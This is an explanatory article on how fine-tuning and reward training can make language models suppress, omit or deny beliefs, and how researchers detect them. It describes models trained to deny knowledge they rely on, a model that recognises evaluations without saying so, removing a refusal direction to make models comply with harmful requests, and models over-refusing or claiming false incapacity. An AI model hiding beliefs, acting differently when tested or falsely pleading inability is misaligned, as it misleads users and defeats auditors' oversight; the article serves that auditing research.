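# Detecting suppressed or unelicited beliefs and concepts in fine-tuned language models

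## What it means for a language model to hold a belief it does not state

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Current models learn from enormous quantities of text, and much of what they learn never appears in their answers. This can happen because nobody has asked the right question, or because later training has made a fact or idea rare in the model's output without anyone intending to hide it. Researchers in AI safety and in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained models) look for this unstated content by questioning the model in less ordinary ways or by reading the numbers it computes while it processes text.

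### How developers make a language model

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write a longer text, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

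Models learn this skill in pretraining. Developers feed the model text from the web and other sources, and after each prediction an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues documents, whether or not that answers a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on that base model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

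Fine-tuning, which is any further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples or rewards, accounts for the difference. In supervised fine-tuning, developers keep the next-token objective but change the data to sample conversations, usually training only on the predictions within the reply. In reward training, the model writes several replies, a scoring system grades them, and the update makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The update formula usually also keeps the model close to its starting point. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of reward training, uses a scoring model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. Lambert points out that a supervised example gives the model a specific reply to imitate, while reward training acts on whole replies and also discourages some of them.

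A chat template adds markers that label each message as the system's (standing instructions from the developer), the user's or the assistant's. The text given to the model ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. A chatbot is therefore still continuing a document, one in which the assistant speaks next. Fine-tuning mostly shapes what the model writes in the assistant's turn, and the behavior it trains may not extend beyond that turn.

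### Activations, and concepts as directions

A language model converts each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. These vectors are called the model's activations. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and uses 3,584 numbers per token. A model predicts the next token using only the last token's vector at the last layer, so any information in the prompt that affects the prediction has to reach that vector.

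A list of 3,584 numbers is also a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in such a space. If h is an activation and v is a direction of length one that represents a concept, the dot product h·v measures how far h lies along v, and a large value suggests that the concept is active. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn. An input about the mountain would produce a vector that lies far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak". Researchers can also change a model's output by increasing an activation along a direction. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they strengthened it, the model's text shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

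*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes limits to the idea that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a direction for common relations such as country and capital, but none for rarer ones such as company and chief executive. A search can also miss information that the model does represent, because the researcher looked for the wrong concept. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, simple classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy when they looked for black versus white pieces, but 99% when they looked for "mine" versus "yours".

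### What "belief" and "concept" mean here

A concept is something the model can represent internally, such as a topic, a trait or a hypothesis, whether or not the model believes it is true of anything. For example, a model that processes a novel about a seizure represents seizures, but it doesn't necessarily represent any real person as having had one.

A belief is a proposition that the model represents as true and relies on in producing other outputs. This definition is functional and does not depend on whether the model has experiences. It follows a tradition that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) traces to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, in which a belief is an internal state that represents a proposition and plays the right causal role. Herrmann and Levinstein, who also propose criteria for testing whether a model has a belief, illustrate that role with a toy case in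 which a model advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain. If a researcher shifted the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommended a newspaper instead, that would be evidence that the model had been relying on the proposition.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that these systems have unified, human-like beliefs and reserves the word "belief" for carefully specified functional roles, the sense used here. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether the word is useful even in that sense. They gave each model 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney-disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From some of a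 model's answers, they inferred a single number for its degree of belief in each case, then used that number to predict the remaining answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

Much of what a strong model outputs therefore does reflect one underlying belief, at least when the uncertainty is about a yes-or-no question. A model with a hidden belief, which acts on a proposition but denies it when asked, would be an exception, because its decisions would imply one degree of belief and its stated probability another.

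Information in the activations is weaker evidence than either. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. The model's replies flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from activations, ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues call this near-perfect knowledge, which seems premature. A physician had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patient encounters. A probe that recognised only the source of the text would score about 83% on the same measure. Even a probe that did read hazard would show only that the information is available, not whether the model uses it to compose a reply.

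### Four explanations for one silence

Suppose that Dorvexin, a fictional allergy drug, can impair night vision. A medical chatbot describes the drug to thousands of users, mentioning the dose, dry mouth and drowsiness but never the effect on night vision. An outside observer sees only this omission, which could have at least four explanations.

The side effect may be **absent**, meaning the model never learned it. It may be **unelicited**, meaning the model has the fact but the prompts tried so far have not brought it out. It may be **suppressed**, meaning training made the model less likely to express it or act on it. Or it may be suppressed and **denied**, meaning the model also contradicts it when asked. Three tests help tell these cases apart, though the answers below are only tendencies.

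| Case | "Does Dorvexin affect night vision?" | Choosing an allergy drug for a night-shift driver | After further training on unrelated data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absent | A guess, which may shift with the wording | Recommends Dorvexin as readily as for anyone else | Still a guess |
| Unelicited | Usually a correct yes | Usually avoids Dorvexin and may well explain why | Little change at first |
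| Suppressed | Often a correct yes, perhaps played down | Often avoids Dorvexin, giving another reason or none | The side effect may resurface, stay hidden or fade for good |
| Suppressed and denied | A confident no | Avoids Dorvexin all the same | The denial may weaken before the fact does, or both may fade |

The unelicited row includes the word "usually" because even a direct question can fail to elicit a belief. In one experiment in *Inside-Out* (2025), a model failed to produce the right answer to a question in 1,000 attempts, although it ranked that answer above every wrong one once the researchers added it to the list. The chatbot might therefore confirm the night-vision problem in reply to a yes-or-no question but never name it when a user asks for side effects. Sampling ordinary replies is even less likely to reveal a belief. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) found no examples of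 one type of solution in 300 ordinary replies from three models, though the models could reconstruct such content under targeted prompting. Finding none in 300 replies is also compatible with a true rate of one in a hundred, which would still affect many conversations with a popular chatbot.

Fine-tuning can suppress a behavior without penalizing it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone, with no penalty for French. French almost disappeared from its output in fewer than 100 training steps. The model's internal handling of French began to deteriorate only after that point, and until then, adding a little French to the training data quickly restored French output. Similarly, a chatbot fine-tuned on answers that happen to omit the night vision side effect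 could stop mentioning it while still representing it internally.

Whether a model recovers a fact it has stopped stating depends on the later training. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes accuracy on an old task that fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. Retraining on half of the old data restored performance on examples outside that half, so the knowledge had survived. Knowledge can also return without retraining on old data. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts about fictitious people and then trained it only on new people. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered although those facts never reappeared in training, and later eroded slowly. With a different choice of new facts, recall declined steadily instead of collapsing and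 recovering. Most of this evidence comes from small models and artificial data, and in Palit and colleagues' experiment the same training hid the facts and then revealed them. The table therefore lists three possible outcomes. If a fact comes back after unrelated training, it must have been in the model, but if it doesn't, we can't tell whether it was there.

The clearest cases of denial are ones that researchers built. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender. One version of the model learned to answer as if every user were female, and also to deny having any information about the user's gender. When asked directly, it replied that it could not determine the user's gender. Yet on new two-option questions that depended on gender, it picked the answer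 that fit a female user far more often than the original model did. Like the night-shift driver in the Dorvexin example, these questions show the model relying on what it denies. Denials that arise by accident, rather than through deliberate training, are probably less clear-cut.

### Why an open refusal is different

A chatbot could also reply that it does not discuss side effects and that the user should ask a pharmacist. The user then still lacks the fact but knows to look for it elsewhere. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) make this distinction for political topics in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, calling an explicit refusal "hard censorship" and a silent omission "soft censorship". Refusals are easier to count, and made up 3.3% of some 156,000 descriptions of political figures. To find omissions, Noels and colleagues had to compare models, counting an omission when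 one model left out something that most of the others mentioned. This method can detect an omission but cannot explain it, because a model that never learned a detail leaves it out just as a model that withholds it does.

When a model refuses one version of a request but answers another, the contrast can at least show that it has the information. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) posed as a patient with ten days of pills left and no doctor willing to prescribe more, and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus for a schedule to come off the sedative alprazolam. All five graded replies openly declined to give one, though they warned against stopping abruptly. When the request was framed as a consultation from a psychiatrist, all five replies gave a schedule. This rules out ignorance as the reason for the refusals, but it does not isolate the effect of the credential, because the prompts also differed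 in wording and register. Meta's Llama 4 did poorly on both versions of the benchmark's questions, so Gringras could not tell whether it was withholding information or unable to provide it.

### Who needs to know

Omissions matter to users because a missing fact can mislead them as badly as a false one. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of AI systems on medical consultations, models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and most of those errors were omissions. The remedy depends on which of the four cases applies. If the model lacks the night-vision warning, the developer has to supply it. If training suppressed the warning, more information may not help, and the developer would do better to examine what the training rewarded.

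Auditors, who check a model before or during its use, have a further reason to look for unstated beliefs, which can drive the actions they want to predict. The most troublesome example is the belief "this is a test", since a model that relies on it may behave well for the auditor and differently for everyone else. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a test model for this case, deliberately trained to have a known hidden trait. The model emits an arbitrary marker whenever it recognises an evaluation but never mentions the evaluation in words, so researchers can check whether a detection method picks up the recognition without help from the text. Herrmann and Levinstein raise a more everyday concern, that a model interviewing job candidates might base its recommendations on race or gender while giving the employer respectable reasons.

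## How reward training makes an idea rare without forbidding it

Suppose that, before reward training, the chatbot in the Dorvexin example warns about night vision in 2% of its replies about the drug. Nobody on the training team objects to the warning, but replies that include it are slightly longer and more alarming, and the scoring model gives them one point less than replies without it. How often the chatbot gives the warning after training depends on that one-point gap and on one setting of the training run.

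### The arithmetic of a small penalty

Reward training usually has two aims, a high average score and little drift from the starting model. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every reply the same probability and grows as their probabilities separate. For a single prompt, let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of writing reply y, p(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the score. Training then tries to maximise

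J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p₀(y)]

The first sum is the average score, the second is the KL divergence, and β is the price of drift. Lambert works through the algebra in full. The trick is to define another distribution,

q(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ q)

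The first term does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is largest when p equals q. A reply's new probability at the optimum is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

Odds are easier to work with for the Dorvexin warning because Z cancels. If every reply with the warning scores one point below every reply without it, training multiplies the odds of the warning by exp(−1/β). With β = 0.25, that factor is e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. The old odds were 2 to 98, or 0.0204, and the new odds are 0.00037. With no rule against it and a penalty of only one point, the warning now appears in about 0.037% of replies, or one in 2,700.

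| Score gap | β | Odds multiplied by | Share of replies with the warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | e⁻¹ | 1 in 134 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | e⁻² | 1 in 363 |
| 1 | 0.25 | e⁻⁴ | 1 in 2,700 |
| 1 | 0.1 | e⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 1.1 million |

Some developers set β much lower than this. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, used 0.001. The Allen Institute for AI used no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3, its family of open models, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, so the formula shows the direction of the pressure and how steeply it grows, but doesn't predict the result of a run.

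Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every option that the starting model could produce, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse onto a few outputs. The guarantee holds even if a reply appears only once in a million attempts. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that under common settings, such as a low β, the optimum itself concentrates on a narrow set of outputs. It also covers answers with equal rewards. Their exponential factors cancel, so an answer that started out 49 times rarer than another stays 49 times rarer, however high the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward,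 which the KL penalty "merely opposes".

Reward training can make an idea less likely in at least four ways: people may mildly dislike it, training may make other replies more likely instead, the idea may become too rare for training to reward, or a penalty aimed at something else may spread to it.

### A preference for the usual

People who rate replies don't need to dislike an idea to push it down. It is enough that they like familiar text slightly better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to older findings in psychology, such as the tendency to judge easily processed text as truer and better. They model a rater's score as

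r(y) = true quality + α log p₀(y) + noise

where the starting model's own probability stands in for how typical a reply is. Substituting this into the optimum gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ × exp(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Whenever α is above zero, γ is above 1, and training sharpens the starting model's output distribution. Suppose two explanations of a symptom are equally good and raters prefer neither, but the starting model gives one 90% of the time and the other 10%. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and the rarer explanation falls to 1.2%. If γ is 3, it falls to 0.14%.

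To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, the reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base, and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5 Base.

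This is good evidence that ratings tend to be higher for typical text, but it doesn't show that this tendency is always a bias. One of two equally correct replies can be clearer, and clear writing may well be more probable under a base model. We also can't calculate γ for a real model from these numbers, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to per-token probabilities on the scale of one set of ratings, and β differs between training runs.

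The sharpening can be extreme even where no answer is better than another. *SimpleStrat*, a proposal for making output more varied, describes a model that chose rock in 99 of 100 games of rock paper scissors. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) covers prompts that call for choosing evenly among several options. Tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, and on some prompts the favourite led by more than 14 natural-log units, or odds of over a million to one. As the title suggests, the same models could describe the even distribution they failed to produce.

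Zhang and colleagues used that gap to design a prompting method. They ask for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as the direct request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Models asked directly to name a US state kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for states with probabilities, it gave a distribution close to the frequency of state names in a large sample of web text. So at least some of the missing answers had become rare only in response to direct requests.

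### Probability that moves elsewhere

An idea can also become rare when the scoring model neither rewards nor penalizes it. Probabilities add up to 1, so when training makes some replies more likely, it makes others less likely. Suppose the scoring model gives no points for or against the night-vision warning but gives one extra point to a brisk bulleted format. Half of the chatbot's replies already use that format, but none of the replies with the warning do. With β = 0.25, the warning falls from 2% of replies to 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. An auditor who searched the ratings for a penalty on safety warnings would find none.

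The lost probability doesn't always go where the developers intended. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate scoring model, by training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Its objective rewards only a wider gap between the probabilities of the two replies. Lambert describes how a model can achieve this by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Some researchers suspect that the freed probability then goes to replies that appear nowhere in the training data. DPO might therefore make an idea that nobody rated more likely to appear, although Lambert notes that the practical effect is not well understood.

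Researchers documented a loss of variety in tuned models before they could explain it well. Karouzos and colleagues review this earlier work, including a 2024 experiment in which people's essays became more alike when they wrote with a tuned model. Another 2024 study found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety both among replies to one prompt and across prompts. Some later researchers attributed the loss to supervised fine-tuning, and others to DPO.

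Karouzos and colleagues could compare those stages because the Allen Institute released Olmo 3 models from each one. They took 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, drew 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks, and measured how far the replies differed in meaning. The Think models, which were trained to reason at length before answering, lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in DPO, then regained 4% in reinforcement learning. The Instruct models lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning, another 23% in DPO and another 5% in reinforcement learning. Both lines ended with a little over a third of the original variety. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

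These results are evidence against blaming reward training alone for the narrowing. In the Think models, most of it came from imitating replies written by two other models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning can make a model's output either more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. It also states that training on preferences has tended to reduce variety. Imitation also takes probability away from whatever the examples leave out, but the formula with β describes only the reward stage.

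In the Olmo measurements, the variety of wording held steady or rose while the variety of meaning fell, so someone looking for missing ideas may skim 16 differently phrased replies and not notice that they all make the same point. Think lost the most variety on questions that call for a range of views, including 78% of the base model's variety on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values.

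### Ideas that never get a trial

The derivation assumes that training can weigh every possible reply. In practice, reinforcement learning scores only the replies that the model writes. Kim and Kumar's setup draws eight replies per prompt. If the Dorvexin warning appears in one reply in 2,700, only about 3 in every 1,000 groups of eight will include it. Even if the team corrected the scoring model to favour the warning, training would seldom have an example to reward.

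*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) gives an example of where this can lead. Reinforcement learning trained a model to ask users about their preferences before helping them with a medical reasoning task. The eight simulated users had quite different preferences. For example, a researcher wanted rigour and citations, while an artist wanted creativity and analogies. The model asked all eight the same fixed sequence of three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention, and never asked the researcher about citations. This model was the baseline that the paper's own method was meant to beat, so a better-tuned version might have done better.

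In 2025, researchers disputed whether reinforcement learning generally narrows the range of solutions a model tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, studied training on problems with automatically checkable answers. They compared models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. With one attempt, the trained models beat their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of hard mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts.

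A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess right, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25 problems. They found the same crossover in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely. They concluded that reward training had made the models more reliable at reasoning they could already do, but had reduced the range of problems they could solve. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions added new reasoning patterns.

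Later work disputes one of the two claims in that conclusion, that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what its base model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can when training uses a curriculum, meaning a planned order of problems. Order could matter because a model that fails every attempt at a hard problem gets no useful signal from it, but training on easier problems first can raise its success rate until some attempts at the hard one succeed. Yue and colleagues tested particular recipes on models of up to 32 billion parameters, so their results don't establish a general limit on what reward training can teach.

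The claim that training narrows what a model tries has held up better, though this narrowing is common rather than inevitable. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes falling pass@k alongside rising single-attempt accuracy as a frequent result, and attributes much of it to the usual form of KL penalty, which developers could change. In the Olmo 3 experiments, the models trained by reinforcement learning alone kept most of their variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they solved 94–97% within 16 attempts, about the same as every other version. On the same test, however, the reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct model. A solution missing from 256 attempts may also have become rare without disappearing, as the formula predicts.

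Kim and Kumar tested whether models that reason before answering ever follow an unsafe line of thought and then turn back. They gave 1,000 harmful requests to four models: Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, Olmo 3 7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. An automatic classifier rated the harmfulness of the reasoning and of the final answer. For all four models, most of the reasoning fell into the lowest of five bands of harmfulness. In the few cases where the reasoning became harmful, the answer tended to become harmful too. Kim and Kumar describe much of this reasoning as a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made, and argue that it contributes to over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests that look dangerous.

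The test shows that these models rarely produce such reasoning, but not why. It covered only finished models, so it can't separate the effect of safety training from that of everything else the developers did. All 1,000 requests were plainly harmful, and there is little reason to explore how to blackmail someone before declining to help. A model's reasoning could also cover a dangerous reading of a request in neutral words and get a low score from the classifier. The link to over-refusal is still an inference for ambiguous requests, where exploring alternatives would be most useful.

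### Penalties that spread

The formula treats every reply as a separate item with its own score. But a language model produces all of its replies with the same weights, so an update that makes one reply less likely also changes the probability of others that depend on similar internal features.

Kim and Kumar found that a reward can change a model's behavior on requests where it was never applied. They wanted a model that would explore harmful ideas in its reasoning and still answer safely, so on harmful requests they added a reward for harmful reasoning to the reward for a safe answer. When they applied the combined reward to the whole text, the reasoning became more harmful than they wanted. It also became more harmful on ordinary requests, and the answers to those requests became less helpful. Giving the reasoning and the answer separate rewards fixed much of the problem. The effects of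 a penalty can presumably spread in the same way.

Many developers train their models not to claim consciousness, partly because such claims can feed users' delusions. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked whether this training also changes what models say about animals, objects and the supernatural. The team, based mainly at Google, studied the tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

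They trained no model themselves. Instead they altered activations while the tuned models answered questions, in two ways:

- **Removing refusal.** They averaged the activations for 260 harmful requests and for 260 harmless ones, and took the difference as a "refusal direction". Erasing that direction at every layer made the models comply with most harmful requests. Kim and colleagues treat the result as a stand-in for a model without safety training.
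- **Adding consciousness.** They computed a similar difference between texts in which an AI claims to be conscious and texts in which it denies it, and added this "consciousness vector" at one layer.

The models then rated how far various things have minds, feelings, intentions or free will, on a scale from 0 to 10. Other questions covered 13 supernatural beliefs, such as ghosts and telepathy, and belief in God. For comparison, 500 US residents had rated most of the same things in 2023.

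| Average rating | Tuned model | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Mountains, wind, trees and the like | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |
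| Supernatural belief (0–3) | 1.20 | 1.63 | 2.11 | – |
| Belief in God (1–6) | 4.58 | 4.81 | 5.01 | – |

Both interventions raised every rating, and every increase except the one for humans was statistically significant. Neither significantly changed the models' accuracy on tests of reasoning about other people's mental states. On 95 questions from a large US social survey, both moved the models' answers closer to the public's, and the consciousness vector moved them about 2.6 times as far as the other intervention did. When asked about life after death, for example, the tuned models leaned heavily towards no (−0.73 on a scale from −1 to 1), but with the vector they leaned towards yes (+0.53), close to the human average of +0.61.

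Kim and colleagues also measured the angle between the direction for refusing harmful requests and the direction for attributing minds to things, in both the tuned Llama and its base model. The angle was 100° in the base model and 110° in the tuned one, which they take to mean that tuning taught the model to treat talk of minds a little more like unsafe compliance. The angle to a direction for reasoning about other people's mental states stayed at 86°. They also found no significant shift when they replaced mental attributes with physical ones, such as a robot's durability.

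The study concludes that training models to deny their own consciousness suppresses a wider family of beliefs, but the evidence is uneven. The averages hide large differences between models. The tuned Llama rated animals at 6.23, almost exactly the human figure, so the shortfall for animals comes entirely from the two Gemma models, which rated them at about 3. Removing the refusal direction raised the smaller Gemma's rating of its own consciousness from 1.88 to 7.56, but the larger one's only from 0.00 to 0.15. The paper also describes the scale for belief in God in two incompatible ways, so that row deserves the least weight.

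The consciousness vector has a worse problem, because with it the models rated nearly everything at about 7, from televisions to people. Humans rated technology at only 1.86, so the vector does not seem to restore human beliefs. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), which repeated the method on two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, points to a likely reason. The vector made these models more willing to say that they had feelings, but also that they held a passport or a driver's licence. In Qwen the two shifts were almost equal, at 3.5 and 3.4 points. Nearly all of the example texts used to build the vector concern mental attributes, so it may simply capture saying yes to any claim about oneself.

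That criticism doesn't apply directly to the removal of the refusal direction, which left clear differences between televisions, animals and people. But a model that has lost its tendency to refuse may also have become more agreeable about everything. And the comparison with the base Llama reflects all of the tuning, most of which had nothing to do with consciousness. The results make it plausible that penalizing a model's claims about itself also discourages such claims about animals and spirits. To demonstrate this, researchers would need to train two copies of one model, one with examples of denying consciousness and one without, and ask both whether cows are conscious.

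A penalty could also spread by making the model habitually claim that it is unable to answer. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, calls this "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness in psychology. In Lee's example, a chatbot readily analysed other companies and fictional organisations, but when asked about its own provider, it said that the function was unavailable or that it would need internal documents.

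The paper rests on a single 86-turn conversation with one model, whose responses Lee sorted by hand into normal answers, refusals and remarks about the model's own role. It includes an equation for the balance between "alignment pressure" and competence, but Lee presents this as a description of the conversation and measures neither quantity inside the model. Lee also makes no claim about what caused the refusals or how common they are. The provider may have trained the model to avoid the subject, or the model may really have lacked the documents. The model also refused openly rather than silently leaving things out. "Learned incapacity" is a useful name for something to test for, but there is little evidence for it so far.

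### When narrowing is the point

Developers could fairly object that training is meant to do much of this. A base model gives many different answers partly because many of them are wrong. On GSM8K, Olmo 3's base model was right in 56% of single attempts, and Think was right in 93%. In creative writing, the tuned models' stories fell into far fewer types than the base model's, but an automatic judge preferred them more than 97% of the time. Kim and colleagues accept stopping chatbots from making unfounded claims to be conscious, but object that other beliefs seem to be lost along with those claims.

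The objection holds wherever the scores track what is true or useful. But the exponential factor depends only on the score, so if raters dislike mentions of a false side effect and a real one equally, it lowers the probability of both by the same factor. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the good narrowing from the bad on six tasks with checkable answers, by measuring variety again among correct answers only. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 38% of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety had come from wrong answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions, 83% remained, so training had mostly removed variety among correct answers.

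That separation requires an answer key, and there usually isn't one for contested values or for which of a drug's risks a patient should hear about.

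## What fine-tuning leaves in place inside the model

A one-point score gap can cut the night-vision warning to one reply in 2,700, but we can't tell from that rate whether fine-tuning changed the chatbot's activations. The model may still process the word "Dorvexin" as it did before but write about something else. Every method for detecting suppressed beliefs depends on this possibility, because a probe can't recover information that training has removed from the model.

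### Bypassed, overwritten or erased

Training *bypasses* an idea when the weights that encode it survive, but ordinary prompts no longer activate them or other parts of the model block their effect on the output. It *overwrites* an idea when different content replaces it, so that the chatbot now represents Dorvexin as safe for night driving and recommends drugs accordingly. Training that implants new beliefs aims for this. Training *erases* an idea when no trace of it remains in the weights. One training run can do some of each.

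Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of erasure. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights of a model that learned it, and U(θ) the weights after training meant to remove it. The fact is gone if and only if

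I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the final weights would look no different, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so researchers look for signs that the information is still there.

### A detour around toxic text

The most detailed evidence of bypassing comes from an old, small model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. The small neural network in each layer computes

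output = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the incoming activation, kᵢ and vᵢ are vectors of weights, and σ is a function that is close to zero unless its input is positive. Each of the 4,096 pairs in a layer works roughly like a switch. When x points along kᵢ, the layer adds vᵢ to the activation, which makes certain words more likely.

To find the vectors vᵢ that promote toxic language, Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on online comments and selected the vᵢ closest to the probe's direction. Some of these promoted swear words and others insults. They then applied DPO with pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 provocative prompts, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

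The toxic vectors had barely changed, but many tiny changes elsewhere had together shifted x so that it no longer matched the kᵢ that used to trigger them. The shift was similar across prompts, which is the sort of regularity researchers look for when they compare a model with its predecessor. To confirm the explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied just seven of the toxic kᵢ by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

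Toxicity is a style of writing rather than a belief, and training converged after only about 6,000 pairs. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the changes small. If they are right, training without that penalty, such as Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, could alter a model more deeply.

### Refusal directions

The refusal direction that Kim and colleagues erased in their consciousness study comes from 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that removing it largely stops a chat model from refusing and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. If a model answers once the direction is removed, it must still have had the information, so safety training had left it in place.

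In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single direction covers every kind of refusal. They distinguished 11 kinds, including refusals of dangerous requests, of questions too incomplete to answer, and of harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each kind, they computed a direction the same way as Kim and colleagues, from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. They did this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

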